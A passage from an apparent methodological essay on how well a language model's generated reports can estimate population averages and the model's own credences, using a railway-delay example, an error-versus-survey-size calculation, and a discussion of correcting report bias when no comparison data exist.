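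A model can be nearly optimal in Yang's sense and still estimate an average less accurately than a small survey. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale have a variance of 4 and the model misses the average by half a point. Its expected squared error in predicting one person's answer is 4.25, only 6% above the minimum, so it is excellent for a company that wants to predict what the next customer will say. But for a researcher who wants the average itself, the model's squared error is 0.25, and the expected squared error of a survey of n randomly chosen people is 4/n. A survey of more than 16 people therefore does better. In general, the model is as accurate as a survey of v/ε² people, where v is the variance of the answers and ε is the model's error in the average, which can only be measured with human data.

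The railway reports don't meet the first condition because newspapers overrepresent late openings. Yang's argument also depends on training that rewards accurate probabilities, and post-training often doesn't reward them.

### Where there is nothing to compare with

All these corrections require cases in which researchers know both what the model generated and what it should have generated. For an ordinary railway, a planner may be able to collect such cases by waiting for enough comparable lines to open. For the first line of a new kind, there may be no comparable openings. Researchers then have no cases to average for the rectifier or to use in calibrating λ, and they cannot check whether earlier tasks are exchangeable with the new one.

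The problem is worse for the model's credence, because even plentiful opening records show only whether a line was late, not how probable the model considered a delay. The model's stated probability can't replace that measurement, since it may also be distorted, and correcting the reports to match it would only make one output agree with another. Control experiments with implanted beliefs come closest to supplying known credences, but only for altered copies of the model. The researcher still has to assume that the original turns its credences into reports in the same way.

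A second language model trained on the same newspapers isn't an independent source of data. Two models that both write "late" in 70% of their reports may have the same credence about delays, but they may also have learned the same habit of writing about them.

Without outside data, a researcher can still state an assumption and report the range of credences that follows from it. For example, if the model's writing inflates the odds of a late opening by a factor of between 1 and 3.5, a 70% share of late reports implies a credence between 40% and 70%. Generating another million reports would barely change the width of that range.
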